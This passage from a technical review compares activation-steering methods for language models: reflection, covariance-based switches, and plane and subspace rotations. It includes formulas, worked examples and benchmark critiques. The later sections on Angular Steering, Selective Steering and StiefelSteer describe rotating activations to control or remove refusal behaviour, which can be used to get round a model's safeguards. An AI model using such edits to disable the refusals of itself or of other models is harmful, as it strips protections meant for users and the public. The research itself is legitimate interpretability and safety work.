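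Pham and Nguyen see this as a basic limitation of additive steering, because a weak shift changes too few answers and a strong one damages the model. The flip rates alone don't rule out a better setting between 15 and 200, but word-level perplexity on Wikipedia articles suggests that the shift can't go much above 15 without damaging the model.

| Edit | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.71 | 11.95 |
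| Inference-time intervention, α = 15 | 14.20 | 17.05 |
| Inference-time intervention, α = 50 | 133.74 | 4,303.46 |
| Full HPR | 13.72 | 11.96 |

HPR barely changed perplexity on the Wikipedia text. Large turns may be harmless as long as the norm stays the same. But HPR may also have changed the activations very little on this text, either because the probe classed most of them as desirable or because the network predicted small angles. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing what share of the activations HPR edited and how far it turned them.

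HPR helped much less when the models wrote their own answers than on multiple choice, where it added 22 points for Llama 2 and 16 for Llama 3. Pham and Nguyen counted a written answer as correct if its wording was closer to the correct reference answers than to the incorrect ones, which is a crude measure of truth. By this measure, HPR raised Llama 2 from 38.39% to 42.30% and Llama 3 from 43.28% to 44.74%.

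HPR also improved all three models on multiple-choice tests of social bias, simple ethical questions and toxicity. Scores rose by 5 to 12 points on bias and 1 to 7 points on toxicity. The largest gain was on the ethical questions, where Llama 2 rose from 21.74% to 60.87%, but that test probably had very few questions. All six scores on it match whole numbers of correct answers out of 23, which would make the gain nine questions in Llama 2, one in Llama 3 and four in Mistral.

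All the main results come from editing the five layers with the most accurate probes. Editing more layers reduced accuracy on TruthfulQA, and Mistral's accuracy eventually fell below the unedited model's. Pham and Nguyen attribute this partly to errors that build up across imperfect probes.

### What the reflection contributes

Reflection alone did almost nothing, and adding a predicted angle produced the whole gain. The formula for the final vector explains why. Let u be the unit vector that is perpendicular to h and lies in the plane of h and s, on the side toward s. The reflection is then

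h′ = h cos γ₂ + ‖h‖ u sin γ₂

Substituting this into HPR's formula and simplifying gives

ĥ = h cos γ₁ + ‖h‖ u sin γ₁

The angle γ₂ no longer appears. HPR turns each selected activation toward s by the predicted angle, and the result would be the same without computing the reflection. Dalili and colleagues similarly describe HPR as a rotation that starts out toward the mirror image.

Reflection alone and full HPR use the same type of gate and the same hyperplane, and both preserve the norm, so they differ only in the angle by which they turn an activation. Pham and Nguyen conclude that landing on the desirable side of the boundary is not enough. If most of the activations lay close to the hyperplane, reflection would have turned them only slightly, while the angle-predicting network, trained on pairs of different answers, could have predicted much larger turns.

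The ablation leaves open whether the angle has to vary from token to token. If the main problem with reflection was that it didn't turn the selected activations far enough, one fixed angle for all of them might have worked as well. The angle predictor may also act as a second gate, since its target is 0° for activations from correct answers. Testing a fixed angle with the same probe would separate these possibilities.

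Using a trained network to edit each activation is not enough by itself: the "predicted difference vector" could change an activation in any direction and by any amount, yet it lowered the scores of Llama 3 and Mistral on the main test. HPR's restrictions may therefore have helped, but the two methods differ in several ways. Aparin and Gaintseva list three possible reasons for a gain from steering: bringing each token precisely to its target, turning activations further, and preserving their norm. HPR differs from a uniform shift in all three, and its gate is a fourth difference.

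The result for reflection alone is also limited to a direction found by a probe and a hyperplane through the origin. Sadeghi and Becker found that the best probe directions are often poor for steering, at least with addition and rotation, and the midpoint between the two classes may not be at the origin. Reflecting along the difference in means, across a hyperplane through that midpoint, might work better. Later rotation methods, such as Vu and Nguyen's, leave out the reflection and rotate activations directly within a chosen plane.

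## Switching a concept with the least change

Reflection reverses an activation's component along s, but it isn't necessarily the smallest edit that reverses a concept. For erasure, LEACE removes all linear information about a concept with the least average change. Gaintseva and colleagues extend the theory to switching and derive two affine edits: LEACE-Switch, which exchanges a concept with its absence, and MidSteer, which turns one concept into another.

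### Reversing the covariance

LEACE-Switch reverses the sign of c, the covariance between the activations and the concept's label y, without changing its size. Among all affine maps h → Ah + b, it is the one that minimizes

E‖Ah + b − h‖² subject to Cov(Ah + b, y) = −Cov(h, y)

Gaintseva and colleagues solve this with Lagrange multipliers, but the answer also follows from LEACE in a few lines. Assume that activations have mean zero, and let D = I − A, so that Dh is what the edit subtracts. The constraint Ac = −c becomes Dc = 2c. Halving D gives a matrix that meets LEACE's constraint, Dc = c, at a quarter of the expected squared change. The best switch therefore subtracts exactly twice what the best eraser subtracts. For activations with mean μ and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, the formula is

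h → h − 2[w·(h − μ) / (w·c)] c, where w = Σ⁻¹c

If the mean is zero and Σ is the identity, w equals c and the formula reduces to h − 2(h·s)s, where s = c/‖c‖. This is the ordinary reflection along the difference in means, and under these conditions it has the same kind of guarantee as projection. The covariance Σ doesn't have to be the identity, since w and c are parallel whenever c is an eigenvector of Σ.

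The condition on the mean matters in practice because LEACE-Switch reflects activations about the mean of all the data, which is the midpoint between the class means only if the classes are equally common. Otherwise, the class means don't exactly trade places. For example, if the class means along s are again 6 and 2 but only a quarter of the examples have the concept, the overall mean is 3, so LEACE-Switch sends 6 to 0 and 2 to 4. This reverses the gap between the classes, but neither class mean lands where the other one was.

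### Least change or equal length

In the running example, Σ is [[2, 1], [1, 2]] and c is (0.3, 0). LEACE subtracts (x₁ − x₂/2, 0), and LEACE-Switch subtracts twice that, (2x₁ − x₂, 0).

| Edit | Result | Expected squared change | (0, 2) becomes | (1, 1) becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reflection | (−x₁, x₂) | 8 | (0, 2) | (−1, 1) |
| LEACE-Switch | (x₂ − x₁, x₂) | 6 | (2, 2) | (0, 1) |

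Both edits change the covariance with the label to (−0.3, 0). The ordinary reflection preserves every norm, while LEACE-Switch increases the norm of (0, 2) from 2 to 2.83 and decreases that of (1, 1) from 1.41 to 1.

LEACE-Switch does preserve length in whitened coordinates, which are rescaled so that the activations spread equally in every direction. The squared whitened length, hᵀΣ⁻¹h, measures how unusual an activation is, and it equals 8/3 for both (0, 2) and (2, 2). Since x₁ and x₂ tend to rise and fall together, (−1, 1) is a rarer activation than (1, 1). The ordinary reflection sends (1, 1) to (−1, 1), which triples the squared whitened length from 2/3 to 2.

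So the edit with the least average change may not preserve each activation's norm. The ordinary reflection keeps each activation's length but makes the correlation between x₁ and x₂ negative. LEACE-Switch changes individual lengths but preserves the covariance matrix and therefore the average squared length, which is 4 in the example.

LEACE-Switch moves activations less than the ordinary reflection does because it only has to reverse a covariance over the whole dataset. The ordinary reflection reverses the component along s of every activation, moving each one to the nearest point with the opposite component.

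A user who wants both properties can make the norm a constraint and then look for the least change, as Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, do. For each activation, their method considers all vectors x of the same length that have a chosen cosine with s, and searches step by step for the one that minimizes

(x − h)ᵀM(x − h)

Here M is the average of hhᵀ over activations from ordinary text. Plain squared distance uses the identity matrix instead, so changes of the same size count equally in every direction. Nguyen and colleagues object to this because a language model's features cluster, so a step toward a cluster disturbs many of them at once.

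With M equal to the identity, the best edit rotates h in the plane of h and s. For example, let s be the first axis, h = (0, 1, 0) and the target cosine 0.6. The rotation gives (0.6, 0.8, 0). Suppose instead that M has ones on its diagonal and 0.8 between the first and third coordinates, which usually rise together. The best vector is then (0.6, 0.72, −0.35), and the squared change weighted by M is 0.23, compared with 0.40 for the rotation. Lowering the third coordinate partly offsets the effect of raising the first on features that involve both.

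LEACE-Switch doesn't need this refinement. Like LEACE, it is optimal no matter how the measure of change weights the directions, because its constraint applies to the dataset as a whole and doesn't fix the norm or cosine of individual activations.

Nguyen and colleagues found that, in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, their weighted measure of change had a correlation below −0.9 with the model's accuracy across six benchmarks. This is only weak evidence for the measure, because stronger steering would probably lower accuracy and raise almost any measure of change.

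### One-way switches

LEACE-Switch treats every example as either having the concept or lacking it, and reverses that label for the whole dataset. Like ordinary reflection, it therefore works in both directions. Someone who wants to turn horses into motorcycles also turns motorcycles into horses, and most of the data is about neither.

MidSteer gives each concept its own label, z₁ for the source and z₂ for the target, and asks for the smallest affine change f with

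Cov(f(h), z₁) = Cov(h, z₂)

After the edit, the activations should vary with "horse" as they used to vary with "motorcycle". Write c₁ and c₂ for the two covariances and w₁ for Σ⁻¹c₁. For a single pair of concepts, the solution is

h → h + β[w₁·(h − μ) / (w₁·c₁)] (c₂ − c₁)

with β = 1 for a complete switch. The term in square brackets measures how much of the source concept is present, and the edit moves the activation toward the target in proportion. If c₂ is zero, this is LEACE. If the target is simply the absence of the source, c₂ is −c₁ and the formula becomes LEACE-Switch. The source needs a clear linear trace at the chosen layer, because the edit divides by w₁·c₁.

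For example, suppose activations have mean zero and identity covariance, and horses and motorcycles each make up 10% of the data, with c₁ = (0.2, 0) and c₂ = (0, 0.2). MidSteer then sends (x₁, x₂) to (0, x₁ + x₂), while a reflection along the difference between the two class means sends it to (x₂, x₁).

| Group | Average before | After reflection | After MidSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horses | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
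| Motorcycles | (0, 2) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Everything else | (−0.25, −0.25) | (−0.25, −0.25) | (0, −0.5) |

The motorcycle activations don't change because they have no component along w₁. But the horse and motorcycle activations now have the same average, so this one-way switch, unlike the reflection, discards information much as a projection does.

The constraint fixes what happens to the source, but the edit is one-way only if w₁·c₂ is close to zero, because otherwise the target moves too. If a linear predictor could identify both concepts perfectly and each made up a share p of the data, motorcycles would move p/(1 − p) times as far toward horses as horses move toward motorcycles. At p = 1% this return movement is negligible, and at a third it is half as large as the forward movement. At 50%, where the two concepts make up all the data, MidSteer swaps them completely. It is therefore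 better to estimate Σ and μ from a broad sample of text than from examples of the two concepts alone.

A gate can also make a switch one-way, but MidSteer, unlike a gated edit, can go into the weights.

### Horses into motorcycles

Gaintseva and colleagues compared the ordinary β edit, LEACE-Switch and MidSteer in two image generators and several language models. They estimated each concept's covariance from 1,000 prompts and Σ from 50,000 broad prompts, although about 5,000 were enough in Llama-2-7B. In the image generators, they edited the output of every cross-attention layer, since these layers bring in information from the text prompt.

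The table shows results for the image generator SDXL, with β set to switch the concept completely. That value is 2 for the ordinary reflection and LEACE-Switch, and 1 for MidSteer. The test used 80 prompt templates with ten random seeds each. The scores come from CLIP, a model that rates how well an image matches a word. FID measures how much a set of images differs from the set the unedited model produces.

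| Edit | Horse prompts: horse / motorcycle score | Motorcycle prompts: horse / motorcycle score | FID, motorcycles | FID, cows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 / 49.1 | 51.8 / 70.7 | – | – |
| Ordinary reflection | 52.1 / 69.5 | 68.3 / 52.9 | 212.4 | 42.7 |
| LEACE-Switch | 51.2 / 68.8 | 67.6 / 53.3 | 207.6 | 25.2 |
| MidSteer | 51.2 / 68.7 | 51.9 / 70.7 | 12.7 | 23.9 |

All three edits turned horses into motorcycles about equally well. The two reflections also turned motorcycles into horses, but MidSteer left motorcycles almost unchanged, as the theory predicts.

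In the cow column, the ordinary reflection changed images of cows more than LEACE-Switch did, even though it preserved the norm of every output it edited. Accounting for the covariance of the activations seems to have helped more here than preserving their norms, but the two edits also have different zero points, so the covariance may not explain the whole difference. On prompts about legislators, the ordinary reflection had the lowest FID of the three.

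MidSteer does damage the cow concept at higher strengths. At β = 2, twice a complete switch, the cow score on cow prompts fell from 72.7 to 65.9. At β = 3 it was 51.0, and the motorcycle score was 66.7. LEACE-Switch at twice its own complete switch, β = 4, had a cow score of 64.6. At the same multiple of a complete switch, the two edits therefore damage the cow concept about equally, and MidSteer's advantage is that it preserves the target concept.

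The edits were applied to the output of every self-attention layer in Llama-2-7B-chat. GPT-4o-mini then rated the presence of each concept in the text on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Edit | β | Horse prompts: horse / motorcycle score | Motorcycle prompts: horse / motorcycle score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.8 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 9.7 |
| Ordinary β edit | 2 | 2.2 / 7.6 | 0.9 / 9.2 |
| | 3 | 1.4 / 7.8 | 4.9 / 4.4 |
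| LEACE-Switch | 2 | 3.9 / 6.0 | 3.6 / 6.3 |
| | 3 | 1.9 / 7.5 | 5.3 / 3.4 |
| MidSteer | 1 | 9.7 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 9.8 |
| | 2 | 1.2 / 8.6 | 0.0 / 9.8 |
| | 3 | 0.1 / 9.5 | 0.0 / 9.8 |

MidSteer at β = 1 satisfies the constraint exactly, but the model still wrote about horses. Exact erasure with LEACE at β = 1 was just as ineffective in the same model. It lowered the horse score, as rated by another language model, from 8.6 to 8.5. At β = 3 the score fell to 0.2, but scores for five other subjects also fell, from about 8.5 to between 3.3 and 4.6.

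One possible reason is that these edits change only what attention writes. The token embeddings and the MLPs still write "horse" to the residual stream, so reversing the concept in the whole stream may require overcorrecting attention's output. Whatever the cause, the guarantee covers only the covariance at the edited output, not the text the model generates.

The ordinary reflection also worked better in one direction than the other in this model. At β = 2 it turned horses into motorcycles but left most motorcycles unchanged. When the same edit was meant to turn dogs into cats, prompts about dogs still scored 6.8 for dogs, while prompts about cats scored 8.3 for dogs. This could happen if the origin doesn't lie midway between the two concepts.

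Overcorrection affects related concepts. When MidSteer switched chihuahuas to muffins at β = 3, chihuahua prompts scored 0.2 for chihuahuas, while dog prompts still scored 9.5 for dogs. At β = 5, the dog score fell to 3.7.

### Toxicity into helpfulness

Gaintseva and colleagues also tried to switch toxicity to helpfulness in Llama-2-7B-chat. They gave the model prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations and had a classifier score the output for toxicity. Without an edit, the average score was 0.371.

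| Edit | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 3 | β = 4 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary β edit | 0.385 | 0.368 | 0.369 | 0.393 | 0.380 |
| LEACE-Switch | 0.374 | 0.371 | 0.344 | 0.339 | 0.346 |
| MidSteer | 0.388 | 0.343 | 0.309 | 0.330 | 0.281 |

The main comparison is at β = 5, where MidSteer cut toxicity by about a quarter and the ordinary edit did not help. At that strength, the ordinary edit also lowered the average score for four unrelated concepts, such as politeness and mathematics, from 8.46 to 3.11, while both other edits kept it above 8.4.

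A complete switch did not noticeably reduce toxicity with any of the edits. The ordinary reflection scored 0.368, LEACE-Switch 0.371 and MidSteer, at β = 1, 0.388. Toxicity fell noticeably only when the edits went beyond a complete switch. At β = 5, MidSteer makes five times the change needed for a complete switch, but LEACE-Switch makes only two and a half times that change. MidSteer's scores go back up between β = 3 and β = 4, so small differences in the table may be noise.

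The output also did not become more helpful. Its helpfulness score from a reward model was 0.117 without an edit and 0.117 or 0.118 with MidSteer at every strength. Where toxicity fell, the result looks more like suppression than a switch to the opposite quality.

MidSteer had no clear advantage in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The baseline toxicity score was 0.265, and the lowest scores were 0.245 with MidSteer, 0.244 with LEACE-Switch and 0.239 with the ordinary edit. The ordinary edit reached 0.239 only at β = 5, where helpfulness fell from 0.081 to 0.031. At β = 3, its toxicity score was 0.253 and helpfulness was unchanged.

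### Switches that are not affine

An affine switch can use only linear information about a concept. If the class means are equal, c is zero and there is no covariance to reverse. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) trains an autoencoder instead. Its encoder compresses an activation into a code z that should be independent of the concept, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from z and the concept's label. To switch the concept, the user gives the decoder the opposite label.

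Simai and colleagues prove that this changes only the concept under ideal conditions. The activation must be fully determined by the concept and an independent remainder u, the code must be exactly independent of the concept, and the reconstruction must be perfect. The distribution of u must also have no symmetry. For example, if u is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the encoder could output u for toxic text and 1 − u for other text. The code would still be independent of toxicity and the reconstruction perfect, but switching the label would also flip u.

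In practice, they add only the difference between the decoder's two outputs to the activation, because replacing the whole activation at every token lets reconstruction errors build up:

h → h + β[d(z, non-toxic) − d(z, toxic)]

They applied this at the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B and compared it with a steering vector and with the affine map that matches both the means and the covariances of two classes. They did not include a reflection or MidSteer in the comparison. Since every edit trades toxicity against relevance, they compared settings at which the continuations were about equally similar to their prompts. Without an edit, similarity was 0.387, toxicity 0.163 and perplexity 3.44.

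| Edit | Toxicity / perplexity at similarity 0.35 | Toxicity / perplexity at similarity 0.26 |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | 0.076 / 4.03 | 0.029 / 6.60 |
| Matching means and covariances | 0.078 / 3.94 | 0.018 / 7.66 |
| Autoencoder | 0.074 / 3.81 | 0.018 / 6.86 |

The autoencoder's lead at the milder setting was small. At the stronger setting, the autoencoder removed as much toxicity as the affine map with less loss of fluency. The steering vector left more toxicity but had the lowest perplexity.

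## Rotating activations in a plane or subspace

Rotation can place an activation at any angle to the concept direction s, whereas projection always leaves it at a right angle to s and reflection always produces its mirror image. But rotation also requires the user to choose a second axis, and it mixes the activation's component along that axis with its component along s.

### Angular Steering, step by step

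In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen build one plane for the whole model:

1. Run the model on two sets of prompts, one with the concept and one without, and record the activation at the last token after every normalization step.
2. Compute the difference in means at each recording point, which gives a list of candidate directions. (Vu and Nguyen leave out a point near the final layer, where the signal spikes.)
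3. Take the candidate that is most similar to the others on average and scale it to length 1. This is the first axis, b₁, and serves as s.
4. Find the first principal component of the candidates, the direction along which they vary most. Remove its component along b₁ and scale the rest to length 1. This is the second axis, b₂.

Suppose three layers give the candidates (1, 0.5, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (1, −0.5, 0). The middle one is most similar to the other two, so b₁ is the first axis. The candidates differ only along the second axis, so that becomes b₂. Rotating in this plane leaves the third coordinate unchanged. The plane therefore captures how the estimated direction changes from layer to layer. Vu and Nguyen acknowledge that this choice is a heuristic.

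Let p be the part of h that lies in the plane. A rotation by a fixed offset turns p by the same angle φ for every activation. A rotation to a target angle θ instead replaces p with a vector of the same length at the chosen position:

h → h − p + ‖p‖(b₁ cos θ + b₂ sin θ)

The gated variant, Adaptive Angular Steering, applies this formula only if h·b₁ is positive. The table shows the in-plane component for three activations.

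| Before | Offset of 90° | Target of 90° | Target of 90°, gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (−4, 3) | (0, 5) | (0, 5) |
| (4, −3) | (3, 4) | (0, 5) | (0, 5) |
| (−3, −4) | (4, −3) | (0, 5) | (−3, −4) |

Rotating by an offset keeps the three activations distinct, while rotating to a target angle makes them identical because it discards each activation's angle in the plane and keeps only its length.

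Gated rotation to a target angle can treat nearby activations very differently. With a target of 180°, it sends (0.1, 5) to about (−5, 0) but leaves (−0.1, 5) unchanged. A gated reflection would move the first point by only 0.2. Activations near the boundary are the most likely to be on the wrong side by mistake, so a gating error has a larger effect with a target angle than with a reflection.

Vu and Nguyen apply the edit after each normalization step, so each sublayer receives a rotated copy while the residual stream keeps the original activation. Offsets at successive layers therefore don't add up directly, whereas they would if the edit were made in the stream itself. The gated edit slowed text generation by less than 4% in all six models they timed.

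### Are addition and projection special cases?

Vu and Nguyen call addition and projection special cases of rotation because, once norms are fixed, both turn h within the plane of h and s. If u is the unit vector along the part of h that is perpendicular to s, the rescaled result is

‖h‖(s cos θ + u sin θ)

Projection gives a θ of 90°, while addition can give any θ between 0° and 180°, depending on α and the original h. The claim is correct in this form under two conditions.

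Adding a vector to an activation can change the activation's length. If the addition comes before RMSNorm, the normalization removes this change from the sublayer's input, but the residual stream still carries it. If the vector were added after normalization, where Vu and Nguyen place their own edit, the altered length would reach the sublayer's weights.

The other condition is that the plane contains h, so the plane changes with each activation. Angular Steering instead uses one fixed plane. Take h = (3, 4, 12), with s along the first axis and the first two axes as the fixed plane. Projecting out s and rescaling to the original norm gives about (0, 4.1, 12.3). Rotating to a target angle of 90° in the fixed plane gives (0, 5, 12). No rotation in that plane can match the projection result, because none changes the third coordinate. Angular Steering as Vu and Nguyen run it is therefore a different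 edit from addition and projection rather than a generalization of them.

Large rotations have very different effects in the two kinds of plane. In the plane of h and s, the vector u holds everything in the activation except the concept. Rotating to 30° makes that content half as long as it is at 90°, rotating to 0° deletes it, and rotating to 270° reverses its sign. Rotating in a fixed plane leaves the content outside that plane unchanged at every angle.

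Vu and Nguyen compared the planes by steering to angles at 10-degree intervals around the circle and measuring the perplexity of the generated text under the unedited model.

| Model | No edit | Fixed plane: mean / highest | Plane of h and s: mean / highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.6 | 2.1 / 2.7 | 4.8 / 33.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 | 9.4 / 15.7 | 15.3 / 62.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.2 | 2.2 / 2.3 | 8.3 / 35.1 |

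Rotating activations in the plane of h and s also lowered benchmark scores, except near 90°. Vu and Nguyen attribute this to other features in that plane. A simpler geometric explanation is that a typical activation starts close to 90° from s and loses more unrelated content the further it turns. The comparison is a reason to avoid large turns in the plane of h and s, but it provides little evidence about projection, which always stops at 90°, or mild addition, which stays close to 90°.

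Low perplexity doesn't prove that text is good, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Gemma-2-9B's lowest perplexity under rotation in the plane of h and s was 1.2, well below the unedited model's.

### Results around the circle

In a test on emotions, Vu and Nguyen built a plane from sad and happy prompts, and a second language model rated the output for happiness. The rating was low at 0°, rose until about 140° and dropped again between 290° and 310°. It was still climbing at 80° but high at 280°. Both angles give the same component along b₁, so the second axis must also affect the output.

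Their main experiments tested refusal, which changed with the rotation angle in all six models, though least in Gemma-2-9B. To check for side effects, they ran the gated edit at 36 angles on 100-question versions of six benchmarks. In most models, scores stayed close to the unedited model's at every angle. The exception was Qwen2.5-3B, whose scores dropped on every benchmark between 160° and 280°. Part of its drop on math problems came from correct answers given in the wrong format.

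Without the gate, the models with 7 to 14 billion parameters wrote coherent text at every angle. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B produced incoherent text over a wide range of angles, including stock phrases in other languages in reply to English prompts. In Qwen2.5-3B, perplexity was well above the baseline at more than half of the angles. Vu and Nguyen suggest that smaller models have to pack more features into the same plane, so rotating activations in it disturbs more of them.

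The benchmark results may be due more to the gate than to the rotation. The gate applies the rotation only to activations on the harmful side of the direction. Activations from ordinary benchmark questions mostly fall on the other side, so the edit probably left most of them unchanged. The ungated results are better evidence of what rotation itself does.

Vu and Nguyen also rotated activations in planes spanned by two random directions, which had little or no effect on refusal in five of the six models. Like a single random direction, this is a weak control, because a random plane in 3,584 dimensions typically contains only about 2.4% of an activation's length. A plane spanned by the concept direction and one random direction is a more informative control. Rotating in it changed refusal less strongly and less smoothly in most models, but still worked well in Qwen2.5-7B.

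### Does the target-angle formula change the norm?

In *Selective Steering*, Dang and Ngo offer another explanation for the collapse of small models. They argue that the target-angle formula fails to preserve the norm and that the distorted activations ruin the output. Their proof, in an appendix, sets θ to 0, where they expect the formula to change nothing. They correctly show that the edited vector h′ differs from h unless p already points along b₁, but they then conclude from h′ ≠ h that ‖h′‖ ≠ ‖h‖.

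That step is wrong, because two different vectors can have the same length. The formula keeps h − p, which is perpendicular to the plane, and replaces p with another vector in the plane of length ‖p‖. By Pythagoras' theorem,

‖h′‖² = ‖h − p‖² + ‖p‖² = ‖h‖²

The target-angle formula preserves the norm at every angle, provided that b₁ and b₂ are perpendicular unit vectors. Dang and Ngo's formula has the same requirement. For example, if b₁ and b₂ lie along the first two axes, a target of 0° sends (3, 4, 12) to (5, 0, 12), and both have norm 13. A target of 0° is meant to turn the part of each activation that lies in the plane to point along b₁, not to leave the activation unchanged.

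Selective Steering uses Vu and Nguyen's plane but rotates by a fixed offset, without a gate, and only in layers where the two class means have opposite signs along s. The table gives two percentages for each edit. The first is average accuracy on five 100-question benchmarks, at the angle where the edit had the strongest effect on behavior. The second is the share of repeated four-word sequences in the output, averaged over all angles for the rotations.

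| Edit | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 / – | 68.4 / – | 57.6 / – |
| Projection | 67.6 / 1.8 | 66.2 / 2.2 | 59.0 / 1.4 |
| Target angle, all layers | 50.0 / 9.9 | 0.2 / 27.3 | 0.2 / 82.4 |
| Target angle, gated, all layers | 67.2 / 6.5 | 59.8 / 18.2 | 20.0 / 41.6 |
| Selective Steering | 68.0 / 10.7 | 68.4 / 2.4 | 58.0 / 1.8 |

Selective Steering kept accuracy at the unedited level in all three models. It also stayed below Dang and Ngo's perplexity limit at every angle in all eight models they tested. It did much better than the gated target angle in the two small models but no better in Llama-3.1-8B, where it had the most repetition of any edit. Plain projection did about as well on accuracy and had the least repetition.

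In all eight models, the four scores of the ungated target angle for the steered behavior match those of an additive baseline to four decimal places. Two different edits are unlikely to agree so exactly, so one set of results may be a copy of the other.

To test the effect of the formula alone, Dang and Ngo ran both versions in the same selected layers of three models, with the same number for the angle. The offset strongly affected behavior and the target angle had almost no effect, which they take as evidence that preserving the norm is essential. But the same number produces different rotations in the two formulas. For an activation at 80° in the plane, an offset of 200° leads to 280°, while a target of 200° leads to 200°. Dang and Ngo had chosen the number that worked best for the offset. In their main experiment, where each method used its own best angle, the gated target-angle edit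 affected Gemma-2-9B almost as strongly as Selective Steering did. This suggests that the target angle's weak effect in the first comparison came from the choice of number rather than a defect in the formula.

The choice of layers is a more plausible cause. When Dang and Ngo applied their offset formula to every layer, it had a weaker effect, and they report that small models lost coherence even though the edit preserves the norm exactly.

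This selection of layers is also particularly important for offset rotation. In most models, the best offsets were between 180° and 270°. An offset of 180° reverses both components in the plane, so it acts on s like a reflection without a gate. Like reflection about zero, it therefore requires the origin to lie between the classes, and Dang and Ngo's rule selects exactly the layers where it does.

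To find out what causes the gain, one could run the target-angle formula in the selected layers at its own best angle. If it matched Selective Steering, the choice of layers would explain the gain. If it still did worse, the cause would be the difference between rotating by an offset and rotating to a target angle, since both formulas preserve the norm.

### Turning toward the concept: Spherical Steering

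You, Deng and Chen (2026), in *Spherical Steering*, do without a second axis. They turn each activation along the shortest arc toward s, in the plane of h and s. If θ is the angle between h and s, and t is the fraction of that angle to cover, the edit is

h → [sin((1 − t)θ) / sin θ] h + [sin(tθ) / sin θ] ‖h‖s

For h = (−3, 4) and s = (1, 0), the angle θ between them is about 127°. Rotating h halfway to s gives (2.2, 4.5), and rotating it all the way gives (5, 0). Householder pseudo-rotation uses the same formula with the mirror image of h in place of ‖h‖s.

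At t = 1, only the concept remains. An activation that starts at 90° keeps 59% of its unrelated content at t = 0.6 and 31% at t = 0.8. Adding a steering vector with a separate α for each token would turn the activation the same way. So apart from its gate, Spherical Steering differs from that method only in keeping the norm.

The gate sets t from the cosine c between h and s. You and colleagues define it through a probability distribution on the sphere, but it simplifies to

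δ = −tanh(κc), t = α(δ − β)/(1 − β) if δ > β, and t = 0 otherwise

Here κ sets how sharply the gate opens, β sets where it opens, and α is the maximum turn. (These β and α are not the edit strength and shift of the earlier formulas.) Sadeghi and Becker, who used the method in a second test of probe and steering directions, set κ to 20 and β to −0.15. With those values, the gate opens most of the way within a narrow range of angles: a cosine of 0.05 gives no turn, 0 gives 13% of the maximum, and −0.05 gives 79%.

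You et al. tested the method on TruthfulQA. The first number in each cell is multiple-choice accuracy in percent, and the second is the combined score for truthfulness and informativeness.

| Edit | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 / 48.2 | 35.9 / 74.4 |
| Inference-time intervention | 37.7 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 67.8 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 36.0 / 49.7 | 40.2 / 68.0 |
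| Spherical Steering | 50.0 / 54.6 | 48.7 / 77.8 |

The Llama model also improved from 83% to 95% on a test of cause and effect and from 75% to 89% on choosing story endings. Gains on MMLU and two other benchmarks were below three points.

Since neither additive method has this gate, the table can't separate the effect of rotating from that of gating. In another experiment, without the gate, You and colleagues increased the strength of rotation and of addition and tracked effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions the activations occupy. When both edits had reduced it by about 50, rotation was 8 to 10 points more accurate on multiple choice. This is better evidence for rotation, although each token still turned by a share of its own angle, while addition moved all tokens by the same vector. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026), a study of safety steering, reports that a norm-preserving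 rotation protected better against harmful prompts than a matched additive update.

Strong rotation is as destructive as we would expect from the geometry. You et al. varied the maximum rotation at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, with β set to −0.05.

| Maximum turn α | Multiple choice | Truthful | Informative | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 27.1 | 37.9 | 95.8 | 36.2 |
| 0.4 | 32.4 | 48.8 | 96.5 | 47.1 |
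| 0.6 | 37.1 | 75.4 | 71.6 | 54.0 |
| 0.8 | 44.4 | 93.6 | 25.3 | 23.7 |
| 1.0 | 46.2 | 96.9 | 11.7 | 11.4 |

As α increased, multiple-choice accuracy kept rising while the written answers became nearly useless. A user who tuned α on multiple choice alone would therefore choose the worst setting for written answers. A stricter gate helps. In Qwen2.5-7B, the combined score fell sharply beyond α = 0.6 without a gate, but stayed stable up to α = 1 with β at 0.3.

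Aparin and Gaintseva recommend setting the angle and the norm separately, instead of using a single additive strength that changes both. Spherical Steering controls the angle directly, but its results show that the angle needs its own limit.

### Learning the subspace

All the planes so far depend on an estimated concept direction. Bunin, Bylinkin and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering*, learn both the subspace and the rotation by gradient descent. Their method, StiefelSteer, multiplies each activation by the matrix

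M = I + B(Q − I)Bᵀ

The n columns of B are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, and Q is an n × n rotation matrix. Bᵀh lists the activation's coordinates in the subspace, Q turns them, and B carries the change back to the full space. Written out, the result is

Mh = (h − BBᵀh) + BQBᵀh

The first part lies outside the subspace and is unchanged. The second part has the same length as BBᵀh because Q is a rotation, so M preserves the norm, again by Pythagoras' theorem. The inverse of M is its transpose. If Q is the identity, M is also the identity for any B, so training can start from the unedited model.

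When n = 2, B = [b₁ b₂] and Q is a rotation by φ, this is Angular Steering with a fixed offset. Bunin and colleagues say that every earlier rotation method they know of is the case n = 2. If the same matrix must apply to every activation, that is true only for fixed offsets, because rotation to a target angle and Spherical Steering need a different matrix for each activation.

The loss rewards the desired responses on one set of prompts and penalizes changes to the model's predictions on another. After each training step, a correction makes the columns of B perpendicular again and keeps Q a rotation. For a model with 3,584 dimensions and n = 35, the edit needs about 127,000 numbers per layer, compared with 12.8 million for an unrestricted matrix.

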